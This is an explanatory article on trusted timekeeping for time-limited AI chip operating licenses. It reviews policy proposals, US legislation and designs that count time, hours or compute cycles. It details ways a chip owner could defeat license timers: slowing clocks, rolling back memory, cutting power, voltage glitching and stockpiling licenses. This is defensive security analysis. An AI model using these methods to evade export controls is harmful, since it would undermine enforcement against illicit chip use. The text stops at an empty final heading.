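# Trusted timekeeping for time-limited AI chip licenses without network access

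## Why an offline chip needs its own measure of time

An operating license for an AI chip is a signed message that lets one particular chip run for a stated time or amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new message. The chips are accelerators, the data-center processors that companies build for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100. The United States restricts their export to China, mainly by requiring sellers to get an export license before shipping. An export license does not control a chip that someone resells or smuggles after delivery. An operating license would still limit that chip's use, because the check takes place inside the chip.

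Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the company had complied with the export rules.

A license that lapses doesn't depend on a message reaching the chip, as a remote off switch does. Suppose a regulator learns that a few racks of accelerators have ended up with a banned buyer, and the manufacturer had built a shutdown command into every chip. The buyer can block the command by unplugging the network cable, filtering the traffic, or putting the racks in a metal-lined room that radio signals can't enter. The accelerators will keep running, because they need only electricity and data, and the data can come in on disks. The regulator will see only that no acknowledgement came back.

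A chip with an expiring license runs only while it holds a current permission, so the regulator can shut it down by declining to renew. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. Shielding the chip from messages now works against the buyer, who needs the renewal to keep it running. The renewal doesn't require a network, since a technician can bring it in on a memory stick. "Offline" here therefore means that the chip has no network connection it can rely on. Messages may still reach it, but the owner handles all of them first.

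A chip stolen the day after a renewal keeps working for the rest of its license term. With six-month licenses, a smuggler therefore gets up to six months of use, and about three on average if thefts fall at random through the term. Shorter terms reduce this, but honest data centers then have to renew more often, and one lost message can stop them. The larger drawback of time-limited licenses is that the chip needs an internal clock to tell when the term has ended, which a shutdown command does not require. If the owner can freeze that clock, the license never expires.

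### How a chip could check a license

The proposals differ in detail, but a license check would work roughly as follows. Most of it happens in firmware, the low-level software that starts the device before any of the owner's programs run. To request a license, the chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The owner sends the nonce and the chip's serial number to the license issuer. The issuer writes a short message stating the chip, the nonce and the amount of time allowed, then adds a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can compute from the message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip holds the public key. If the owner changes "six months" to "sixty", the chip rejects the license because the signature no longer matches the message. If the owner submits last year's license, the signature is valid, but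 the chip rejects the license because it contains the wrong nonce.

After accepting a license, the chip should store it, along with a record of how much of it remains, in non-volatile memory such as flash, which keeps its contents without power. However, someone with physical access to the board may be able to copy the contents of flash and write them back later. For facts that must never be reversed, designers can use one-way fuses, on-chip bits that the chip can write once and never reset. A chip has a limited number of these fuses, so designers have to use them sparingly.

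A clock reference, usually a small quartz crystal oscillator on the circuit board, sets the rate of a chip's clocks. If the crystal ticks 25 million times a second, a counter that has gone up by 25 million has measured one second, provided the manufacturer's original crystal is still on the board. Many computers also contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security component that holds keys, counters and a timer. It is an obvious place to look for a clock that the owner cannot simply set.

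### What the owner controls

In most computer security the owner and the device are on the same side. The owner of a phone wants its clock to be right and wants strangers kept out of it. Here the attacker is the person who has the chip, and that person controls nearly everything a clock depends on:

- The power. A counter that runs on electricity stops when the owner pulls the plug. If it also starts again from zero, an owner who reboots every month never reaches the sixth.
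- The clock signal. Swap the crystal for a signal generator at half the frequency, and a counted six months takes a year.
- The stored data. The owner copies the license records on the first day and writes them back on the last, and the license is as good as new. Tricks that make a device act on an earlier time or an earlier state go by the name of rollback.
- The incoming messages. A chip that asks the outside world for the time gets whatever answers the owner chooses to forward, at whatever moment the owner chooses.

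Signatures stop the chip's owner from forging a statement that today is March 1, but not from delivering a genuine March 1 statement in August. The chip can include a nonce in its request, which proves that the reply was created after the request. But the owner can hold the reply for two months, and a chip with no timer of its own can't detect the delay. So even a chip that gets the date from outside needs its own measure of time, if only to bound how old a reply might be.

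There is one piece of good news for the designer, which is that the owner gains in only one direction. Nobody cheats a license by making the chip count too much time. If a timer runs at some fraction *r* of its proper speed, a license of length *T* lasts *T*/*r* in the real world. A timer that is 10 percent slow stretches six months by about 20 days, which a regulator could live with. One that is 1 percent fast costs an honest owner less than two days. An ordinary quartz crystal is far better than either. What ruins the scheme is an attack that the owner can push without limit or repeat as often as they like, so that *r* goes to zero: a frozen counter, or a restored memory image that works every time. A license timer can therefore be a rather poor clock, so long as nobody can make it a very slow one. (Erring on the fast side isn't free, though. A timer that jumps ahead because of a fault,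 or because a saboteur got at it, shuts down a data center whose owner did nothing wrong.)

### Where the proposals come from

Two publications from January 2024 set out the idea of time-limited chip licenses for policymakers. One is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It covers "on-chip governance", meaning rules that the hardware itself enforces, and treats the operating license as the part that helps make the rest enforceable. CNAS had in mind owners who got a chip in breach of an export agreement and users who refuse a legally required verification process. A dedicated security module would block the chip if it lacked up-to-date firmware or a current license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, as with some commercial software.

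CNAS found that much of the necessary technology already exists on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. But commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a smuggler's customer is likely to be. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close this gap, and it proposed doing so in stages. Firmware updates could bring an early form of the license to exported chips in the short term. Next would come chips that show permanent traces of tampering, which is enough where inspectors can visit, and later chips that resist tampering. These stages matter for a timer because a design that relies on inspectors noticing a swapped crystal may be adequate in a data center that admits them but worthless in an undisclosed warehouse.

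The other publication is a RAND working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. They called their version "offline licensing", a name still in use. They started from export policy and the possibility that the government could exempt chips with such mechanisms from controls that would otherwise block their sale. Not all later designs rely on the date. The researcher James Petrie has drawn up designs that meter a chip's use instead.

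The idea's main advocate in Congress is Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked as a particle physicist and designed several chips before entering politics. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was preparing a bill to track chips after sale and keep improperly licensed chips from starting up. He explained the plan later that month in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025).

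Foster starts with tracking. A trusted device in the data center sends each accelerator a cryptographic challenge, which the accelerator signs and returns. If the round trip takes under 10 microseconds, the speed of light puts the chip within a mile. Foster described a data center in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection and was empty when the inspectors came back a week or two later. Tracking can reveal such a theft but can't undo it, so the chip also needs a license. Each time the chip starts, its boot sequence looks for a currently valid license and stops if there is none. To check whether the license is current, the chip needs a source of time that it can trust. Foster named two candidates, a time server on the internet and a timer inside the GPU module (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for Nvidia's kind of accelerator). Nvidia's modules, Foster said, already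 have a TPM (trusted platform module) with such a timer. With that timer, the owner could refresh the license once every six months, and the chip could check it at every boot without a connection.

This design depends on how the TPM's timer behaves when the power goes off. Foster also flagged that the chip must be protected against rollback and must always go through secure boot, a start-up sequence that runs only firmware with a valid signature. Foster found Nvidia's public documents unclear on whether a debug mode bypasses secure boot. Because the check happens only at boot, an owner with a reliable power supply could also start a machine on the last valid day and leave it running. A real design would have to repeat the check while the chip is running.

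Foster wants the license to do more than counter smuggling. Renewing it every six months gives the issuer a regular occasion to ask what the owner of a large cluster is doing with it, and gives the owner a reason to reply. Foster would split the signing key among the countries that control the chip supply chain, so that, say, any four of six could grant a license and no single government could withhold one. The split is politically motivated, but it also has a practical benefit for honest owners, whose chips stop if the issuer is unable or unwilling to sign.

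### What US law requires in December 2026

No federal statute requires an accelerator to carry an expiring license, and the bill closest to passage would not change that. The bill was originally closer to Foster's plan. As Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported accelerators and a year to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That phrase is broad enough to cover an expiring license, and it fits Foster's description in the talk of something to be studied but not mandated. If the Secretary judged a further mechanism appropriate, the bill required the Secretary to mandate it within two years of finishing the study.

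The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised version on March 26, 2026, and on June 28 Huizenga filed a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment gives the Secretary a year to require that exported accelerators have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. This requirement can be quite undemanding, since on-site audits, periodic attestations from a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for, and ping-based location checks all qualify. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

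The June amendment does not mention licenses that expire. It drops the study of illicitly acquired chips and their functionality from the list, leaving only a catch-all for any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate against unauthorized use. Under a new clause, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and the first example is a kill switch. An operating license hinders functionality on purpose, so it is hard to see how it would fall outside that description. Read strictly, the clause removes a duty without forbidding anything, and a determined Secretary might argue that the catch-all still lets them require such licenses. I would not expect a chip designer to rely on that argument.

 

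The timetable has also loosened. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's March version with the original and calculated that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment, with two years for the study and two more for the Secretary to act on it. The March version also changed the original "shall" to "may". Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the June amendment keeps the same periods and the word "may".

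The final wording could still differ. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defense package. Congressional leaders had not yet released the package's text. Faisal says the act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, which matches the June amendment, and does not suggest that it would require an operating license.

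Foster is still pursuing the idea. In a November interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America summarized in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could implement the act's tracking measures. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called those measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the exchange was about tracking, so it is not evidence that a tamper-resistant license timer is feasible. Foster also plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. That check is easier to build than the six-month offline license of the 2025 talk, but it would not affect a chip whose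 owner never connects it.

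## Deciding what the license should count

Foster's six-month license could end on a fixed date, such as June 30, regardless of use, or after 4,320 hours (180 days) with the power on. It could also end after the chip has done a set amount of work, counted in clock cycles or arithmetic operations. The designer has to choose among these first, because the choice determines what the hardware must measure. To enforce a date, the chip must account for time spent switched off, whereas an allowance of hours or work only requires it to add up what happens while it runs and store the total.

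The choice among the three limits makes little difference in a busy data center. An accelerator running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, completes about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ cycles in 180 days, and a license with any of the three limits would expire in the same week. The expiry dates differ when a chip spends time in a crate, on a shelf or idling, and a smuggler can arrange all of these.

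### What each limit promises and costs

A license that expires on a fixed date gives the issuer the most certainty. If the date is June 30, the chip does not run after that day, wherever it is and however little its owner has used it, so the issuer can work out from its own records which chips should have stopped working. However, an honest owner loses licensed time while the chip is in transit, in repair or waiting for a building to get its grid connection. The chip also needs either a clock that keeps running while everything else is off or a trustworthy way to learn the date when the power returns.

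A license that limits powered-on time does not run down while the chip is in storage, and its timer needs no battery. The issuer can cap the total hours but cannot tell when the owner will use them. Data centers rarely switch accelerators off, so an owner whose cluster sits half idle uses up the allowance as quickly as one who keeps it busy.

A limit on work doesn't count idle time, and it tracks what most regulators worry about, the amount of computation that someone can put into an AI model. But chips in a large operation use up their allowances at different rates, and a training job spread over a thousand of them can stall when the most heavily used one runs out. The meter can count cycles or operations. Cycles pass whether or not the chip does useful arithmetic, so a cycle count is close to a count of running time. A newer accelerator also does more computation per cycle than an old one,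 so an issuer who counts cycles has to set the allowance for each chip model. Counting operations is closer to what regulators worry about, but the meter then has to count every kind of operation that the owner could switch to.

The table applies all three limits to four cases. In each case the issuer has just activated a license for 180 days, 4,320 powered-on hours or 2.6 × 10¹⁶ cycles. The timers work perfectly and keep their totals through a power cut. "Half speed" means the owner has turned down the compute clock with an ordinary power-saving setting, without altering the timer.

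| Case | License ends on a date | License ends after powered-on hours | License ends after an amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief stores the chip for a year, then uses it | Chip never starts; the license ended six months ago | Runs for 180 days | Runs for 180 days at full speed |
| Shipping takes three months longer than planned | Buyer loses 90 of the 180 days | Buyer loses nothing | Buyer loses nothing |
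| Owner runs the chip at half speed | Stops on day 180 with half the work done | Stops on day 180 with half the work done | Lasts 360 days and does all the work |
| Owner keeps the chip powered but paused for a year | License ends on day 180 | Allowance runs out on day 180 | Allowance is intact, if the meter stops when the chip pauses |

The stored chip matters most to a regulator. Only a license tied to the calendar date enforces a deadline. Limits on hours or work cap total use, but a thief can store the chip and use the full allowance later. Pausing the chip has the same effect under a work limit, although the allowance on a cycle meter may keep falling if the meter counts a clock that ticks while the compute units are idle.

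The shipping delay doesn't rule out dates, because the chip can ship without a license and receive one when the buyer reports that it has arrived. The buyer has to exchange messages during installation, but a chip stolen in transit won't run. This is safer than starting the 180 days when the buyer first switches the chip on, because the term would then never start for a stolen chip.

### Saving an allowance for later

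The table assumes that the owner has one license. An owner with several can save the spares for later, and how much this helps depends on design details largely unrelated to the timer.

James Petrie has published two designs that handle this differently. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a license that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update. The sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or just under seven days at an H100's speed. It names one chip and carries a license number, and the chip accepts it only if that number is higher than the last one it used. The owner loses whatever remains of a partly used license when the power goes off. This prevents a thief from storing a chip and using the rest of its running license later, but it doesn't affect unused licenses, which are small files on the owner's disk that do not expire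 with time. If the issuer sends 52 weekly licenses a year and the owner runs the chips half the time, the owner ends the year with 26 unused licenses, enough to run the chips for half a year after the issuer stops signing new ones.

Petrie recognized the problem and suggested that the issuer send new licenses only after the chip has signed a statement that it used the old ones. Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would place thousands of small circuits across the chip, each of which checks licenses for itself and blocks a piece of essential logic without one. Each license answers a fresh nonce from the circuit, so saving it for later is useless. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on and falls by one with each operation. A hoarder's remaining option is to load a license and then keep the chip powered and paused, as in the last row of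 the table. Keeping a warehouse full of accelerators in this state would be inconvenient but not difficult.

Under both designs, power cuts disrupt honest owners. If a substation fails, every chip in the building restarts with nothing left on its license and needs a new one before it can work, which could take days at a site that gets its licenses by courier. Petrie's firmware design would ideally let a chip hold several licenses to avoid such interruptions, but the spares would also be useful to a thief.

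### Why work is the usual unit, and when a regulator needs a date

Most descriptions of offline licensing since 2024 have followed Petrie in counting work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes licenses as temporary passwords that unlock a specified amount of computational work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. Its list of things a chip could meter, which comes from the RAND working paper, also includes wall-clock time, uptime and energy.

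Counting work suits the group's purpose, which is to govern the training of the largest AI models. The computation in the biggest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year, and a regulator who thinks in terms of computation wants to know how much more a chip can contribute. A chip with 10¹⁵ cycles left can contribute a small, known amount, whether its owner uses them this week or in 2029. Work is also convenient to measure because today's accelerators already count cycles, operations and memory traffic for debugging. Users can reset those counters, though, so a license would need a better-protected version.

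O'Gara and colleagues list a real-time clock as a component mainly to prevent anyone from stockpiling licenses and using them all at once. Each license could carry a time after which the chip would refuse to activate it, in addition to the limit on work. The chip would need to know the date only at activation, which is easier than tracking it continuously. But the owner could still activate the license on the last permitted day, pause the chip and resume later, so a strict deadline needs repeated checks.

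Whether a regulator needs a real date depends mostly on how large the allowances are. If a thief steals 10,000 accelerators with a week of work in each, the worst they can do is run them for a week at some unknown time, which many regulators could accept. With six months of work in each chip, the thief can run the same cluster for half a year and choose when to do so. So Foster's six-month term needs a date, while Petrie's one-week license can probably do without one, provided the owner can't accumulate unused licenses. Smaller allowances require more frequent renewals, a trade-off that O'Gara and colleagues leave open.

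A saved allowance can also become more useful over time. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation, as Ansari (2026) stresses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The same 10¹⁵ cycles may therefore produce a more capable model in three years than they would today.

Other situations require a license that expires on a set date, such as an international agreement to stop some kinds of training on a given day, or an emergency in which governments want every chip to stop within a month. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI development, would allow both usage-limited and time-limited licenses. The choice matters a lot for a pause, because if licenses only limit use, owners who see the pause coming could slow down beforehand and save some of their allowed use for the pause.

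### Writing the requirement down

A designer needs figures for how long a chip may overrun its license and how often an honest owner's chip may stop by mistake, along with a description of the attacker. A requirement that says only that the timer must be secure is too vague to build or test against. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 goals for a device that enforces rules on accelerators, including accurate timekeeping and infrequent false positives, but gives no figure for either.

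Call the longest acceptable overrun *D*, in days. Since a license of *T* days lasts *T*/*r* days on a timer running at a fraction *r* of its proper speed, keeping the overrun below *D* requires

*r* ≥ *T* / (*T* + *D*).

If the regulator tolerates an overrun of 30 days, a 180-day license needs a timer that no attacker can slow below 86 percent of its proper speed, while for a 7-day license the limit is only 19 percent. Shorter licenses can therefore tolerate slower timers, and a designer who can't stop an attacker from halving the clock rate can still meet the requirement by issuing licenses for 30 days or less.

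Spare licenses count against the same limit. An owner with *k* undated spares can run for (*k* + 1)*T*/*r* days in all. With three spare weekly licenses and a clock at half speed, that's 56 days instead of 7. If the licenses limit use and have no date, the owner can pause the chip for as long as they like, so *D* can't be a number of days, and the requirement has to state the overrun in hours of running or in cycles.

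Wrongful expiry needs a numerical limit because clusters are so large. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an error rate that is small for one chip can still disrupt thousands, and they give the example of a frontier developer using more than 100,000 H100s. If each chip wrongly expired once in ten years, a cluster of that size would lose about 27 chips a day. At one wrongful stop per 1,000 chips per year, it would lose about two a week. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners might accept 1 to 2 percent in extra cost under ordinary conditions and about 5 percent if regulations require it, and that budget has to cover stoppages as well as hardware. The designer should set a separate limit for failures that hit every chip at once, such as a faulty firmware release or an issuer that goes offline, because they would not show up in an average rate.

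A chip doesn't have to shut off when its license expires. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues for governing hardware rather than restricting access to models, mentions throttling as an alternative. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, an expired chip drops to 1 percent of its performance, which hardly helps an owner in the middle of a training run. A grace period at half speed would help more, but smugglers would get it too, so it has to count toward *D*.

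CNAS divides attackers into owners who spend little and fear being caught, owners who spend a lot but still want to hide the attack, and owners who don't care who knows. These correspond roughly to a firm dodging fees or paperwork, a clandestine project, and a state. Petrie's off-switch design is meant mainly to resist a covert billion-dollar project and, more ambitiously, a state. According to Ansari, the firm mostly attacks through firmware and license files, the clandestine project can also tamper with voltages and listen to electrical signals, and the state has laboratories that can edit circuits. Against a state, Ansari would accept a design that lets inspectors detect tampering but doesn't prevent it. That makes sense under a treaty with inspections, but it doesn't help against a state that has already left the treaty.

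A requirement for exports to a country with a smuggling problem might then read as follows. Licenses last 30 days. If someone steals 10,000 chips, at most 100 of them may still be running 15 days after their licenses end, against an attacker with a billion dollars, two years and full physical possession. At most one honest chip in 1,000 may stop wrongly in a year. The figures are only illustrative, but a test laboratory could fail a timer against them. (With this overrun, the clock must never run below two-thirds of its proper speed.)

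### Do only the cheats that scale matter?

The 10,000 in that requirement rests on an argument found in much of this literature, that attacks matter most when they can be repeated on many chips. Petrie's firmware proposal gives priority to attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, because many actors can't do delicate work with expensive equipment. Petrie and Aarne ask for full protection against attacks that don't require opening the hardware, but only resistance to those that do. Scale matters because frontier training takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, according to a CNAS (2023) report on smuggling. The report argued that limiting smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would seriously hinder Chinese developers. The actual flow has been much larger. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* cites reports that smugglers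 brought tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024.

If this is right, a designer can ignore a cheat that takes an expert a month per chip. The argument is sound, but it's easy to overestimate how many cheats it excludes. The designer should judge a cheat by how much work it takes on the ten-thousandth chip, after the attacker has worked out the method on the first few.

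Several attacks on a timer cost almost nothing per additional chip. Cutting power to reset a counter takes one switch per rack. Saving up licenses, holding back messages and leaving chips paused take a script at most. An attacker can exploit a known flaw in old firmware on every chip whose owner never installed the fix, unless the hardware refuses old versions. A stolen signing key is the worst case, because the thief can then write licenses for every chip that trusts it. A timer that any of these attacks can defeat is inadequate, whoever the attacker is.

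The next group of attacks targets the circuit board around the chip, for example by swapping the crystal or rewriting a separate memory chip that stores the license record. These attacks need careful manual work, but they could still be practical at scale. If each board takes four hours, 10,000 chips take 40,000 hours, a year's work for about 20 technicians. At $50 an hour, the labor costs $2 million, while the accelerators would be worth $300 million at $30,000 each. Factories have done similar work. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. So the need to modify many chips gives little protection to a timer whose clock signal or stored count is exposed on the board, at least against a clandestine project.

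It is harder to say whether voltage glitching favors a timer or an allowance counter. The attacker disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment of a check to make the check come out wrong. Ansari says that commercially available tools can do this and names the allowance counter as a possible target. Petrie replies that glitches are usually unreliable, and that an attacker would have to fool thousands of separate circuits. A single timer does not have the protection of many circuits. Unreliability only helps if a failed attempt sets the attacker back. If the chip merely restarts, a small device on each board can keep trying. Petrie suggests a detector that wipes the allowance when it senses a glitch, so a failed attempt could lose the attacker the remaining allowance.

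The argument holds up best for attacks that edit the circuits inside the chip. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which cuts and redraws microscopic wiring, and Petrie notes that the common type is too coarse for the features on the newest chips. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A state would do better to tamper with the design or the factory, because one hidden change then reaches every chip in the production run. Bribing someone at the manufacturer to sign altered firmware has the same advantage. Both attacks are hard to carry out, but neither has to be repeated for each chip.

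A designer could therefore define the attacker's limit as a cost per chip instead of a list of forbidden tools. That cost should be a large fraction of what the chip is worth to the buyer, and it should include the chips the attacker ruins while learning the attack. Ruining chips adds little to the cost when the attacker has many, since 100 chips out of 10,000 is a loss of 1 percent.

The argument also assumes that the danger lies in training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and someone who has stolen a model's weights, or downloaded a capable open model, could do a lot with a few hundred accelerators. A regulator who worries about that use should replace Petrie's figure of 10,000 with one in the hundreds. Several attacks that looked too laborious then become practical, including some inside the chip.

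## Counting clock cycles or operations

If a license limits the amount of work a chip does, the chip doesn't need to know the date. It stores a number, subtracts from it while running, and stops when the number reaches zero. Both of Petrie's designs work this way. The 2024 firmware proposal uses a single counter, which the chip's existing control software manages. The 2025 off-switch proposal builds thousands of counters into the circuits that do the computing.

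### One counter in the firmware

When a chip with Petrie's firmware starts, secure boot first confirms that the manufacturer signed that firmware. The firmware then looks for a license in non-volatile memory and checks four things:

- The chip ID in the license matches the chip's own.
- The license number is higher than any the chip has used before.
- The allowance is a sensible figure, so not a negative number, for example.
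- The signature fits the message and comes from the regulator's key.

Only the issuer can sign a license, so checking the allowance can only catch the issuer's own mistakes. The check is still useful because an unsigned counter would store a mistaken allowance of −1 as the largest number it can hold.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware stops the owner from changing the key. But anyone who can sign firmware can also replace the key, which gives the chip manufacturer as much power to unlock chips as the regulator.

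If no license passes, the chip reports that it has none and does not compute until it gets one. If a license passes, the chip first records the license number as used and then adds the cycles to its allowance. This order lets the firmware read the number back and withhold the cycles if the write failed. The allowance then falls as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

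Petrie would keep the record of used licenses in one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and each license burns one, a chip meant to last five years needs licenses of at least 18 days each, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles at an H100's speed. Each restart uses up a license early, which shortens the chip's life slightly. A chip with no safe memory could instead send a request containing a nonce at every boot and wait for a signed reply. The 2025 design takes this approach throughout.

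Petrie gives four reasons for counting cycles. Cycles are the closest stand-in for the time a chip spends in use, which is easy to base a rule on. The design only has to turn chips on or off, so it doesn't need a finer measure. Every AI chip can already count cycles. A chip also probably has several clocks, which the firmware could compare to catch tampering.

### How long a cycle allowance lasts

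Petrie's sample license of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days, on a chip that runs at 2 GHz (2 billion cycles a second). At 1 GHz it lasts a million seconds, or 11.6 days.

Even without interference from the owner, a GPU varies its own speed as its power and temperature change. In the experiments for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the platform did not let the researchers fix the clock speed, and the GPU's built-in governor ran the compute units at 1,335 to 1,410 MHz. The sample license would last 8.2 days at the top of that range and 8.7 days at the bottom. That half-day difference hardly matters for a weekly license, but the same variation comes to about ten days on an allowance meant to last 180 days.

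Slowing the chip doesn't give the owner any more computation, though. Call the allowance *N* cycles, the clock rate *f*, and the most operations the chip can do in one cycle *w*. The license lasts *N*/*f* seconds, and the chip can do at most *wf* operations a second, so the most it can do under the license is

*wf* × *N*/*f* = *wN*.

A license that expires after a fixed number of clock cycles allows the same amount of work at any clock rate. An owner who swaps the crystal for one at half speed doubles the number of days the license lasts, but the $30,000 accelerator runs at half speed for that time.

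An owner can get more work from a license by slowing the clock, because few jobs reach *w* operations in every cycle. Many spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, which runs on its own clock. Suppose the compute units wait 60 percent of the time. The owner could lower the compute clock to 40 percent of its usual rate and leave the memory clock alone. The job would take about as long as before, but the meter would count only 40 percent as many cycles, so the license would cover 2.5 times as much of this work. This takes only an ordinary power setting, with no tampering. The total still can't exceed *wN*, because the owner is only recovering cycles that would have been wasted. An issuer who sets the allowance from the chip's peak speed has already accounted for this gain.

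The argument fails if the meter and the compute units run on different clocks, and accelerators have several. If the firmware counts ticks from a small management processor or a separate crystal, the owner may be able to slow that clock to a fraction *r* of its proper rate while the compute units run at full speed. The license then covers *wN*/*r* operations. At a tenth of the proper rate, a one-week license allows ten weeks of full-speed computing, and if the clock stops, the license never runs out. A chip with an independent timer therefore has to detect when the timer is running slow, which is harder than counting.

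A designer who counts cycles can avoid the problem by putting the counter at the compute units, after the last circuit that can change their clock rate. The counter's position also matters because accelerators save power by stopping the clock in idle parts. A counter in a part that the owner can leave idle would stop while the rest of the chip kept working.

### Thousands of counters in the hardware

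Petrie calls the small circuits in the 2025 design "security blocks". Each controls a piece of essential logic and goes through the same steps:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce from a source of random electrical noise on the chip. Other circuits collect the nonces and send them out to the issuer, usually through the chip's owner.
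3. The issuer signs the nonce and returns it as a license for that one block.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has hardwired into the circuit. If the signature is good, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that passes through the block lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block shuts off its logic again.

The circuits that carry the messages don't need much protection, because someone who tampers with them can only stop a license from arriving. The controlled logic can be as simple as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address, which is Petrie's smallest example. Since a few broken switches would corrupt the chip's results, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control.

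A slow clock does not help the owner in this design, because each block counts operations as they pass through it. The count always advances at the same rate as the work.

However, some blocks are busier than others. The chip starts to fail when any block uses up its allowance, so the issuer has to set the allowance for the busiest block. An owner who spreads the work evenly can then make a license last longer than the issuer planned. Petrie gives no rule for converting a block's operations into days or into the total computation that a regulator cares about. Someone would have to measure the conversion on real workloads for each chip model.

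A compact circuit for checking the signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random source in one published design needs 70. Petrie puts the total at under 40,000 transistors per block. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the chip. Ansari considers this a tight limit once the designer adds glitch detectors and defenses against side-channel attacks, which work out a secret from the chip's power use or timing. The main design doesn't need the side-channel defenses, because its blocks hold no secret. The glitch detectors would still take space, but even if each block tripled in size, 10,000 of them would occupy about 1.5 percent of the chip.

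Petrie would also mix in blocks of other kinds, so that one flaw doesn't unlock everything. Some would use secret keys shared with the issuer, in case a future quantum computer breaks the public-key signatures. Others would use no cryptography. Instead, the issuer and the block would share 10,000 secret bits, and each license would have to reproduce 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licenses, someone who had kept them all would know up to half the secret and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge another. With a one-second delay for each guess, that would take about a year. Petrie's figure of 100 licenses over five years assumes 60 monthly renewals and leaves 40 for restarts.

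The blocks that share a secret with the issuer could also tie a license to a particular chip, a use Petrie doesn't discuss. In the main design, nothing in a nonce shows which chip produced it. A company with licenses for 1,000 accelerators could submit nonces from 1,000 smuggled ones instead, and the issuer would sign them. The company's own chips would then have no licenses, so the issuer would still control how many chips are running. But if a chip were reported stolen, the issuer couldn't cut off that particular chip. Giving each chip a few blocks with its own keys would fix this, because a license made for one chip would fail on another.

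### The signing load

Petrie estimates the odds of a nonce repeating within five years at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses per block per day. Under the same assumptions, the issuer would have to produce 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

An ordinary server could compute the signatures, but keeping the keys safe from theft while doing so is harder. Petrie wants the keys kept in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign messages without releasing the key, and suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. If four of six governments had to sign, as in Foster's plan, they would together produce about 93,000 signatures a second. Every block would also have to check four signatures, unless the governments combined them into one.

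A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 1,000 blocks each would send out 1.6 gigabytes of nonces at every renewal. That fits on a memory stick, but a security officer at an isolated data center may not want to let the file leave. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so the officer couldn't tell whether the file contained nonces or part of a stolen AI model. Petrie acknowledges this concern about stolen data.

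A designer could reduce both problems by having one signature cover a whole chip. The chip would combine its 1,000 nonces into a single 32-byte fingerprint with a hash tree, a standard method that lets anyone check whether a given value was included. The issuer would sign the fingerprint, and each block would confirm with ten short calculations that its own nonce was part of it. A million chips would then need about 23 signatures a second, and the large cluster would send out 3.2 megabytes. But each block would probably need a larger circuit. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research question, and this design is one plausible answer for the issuer's side.

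### Cheating the meter

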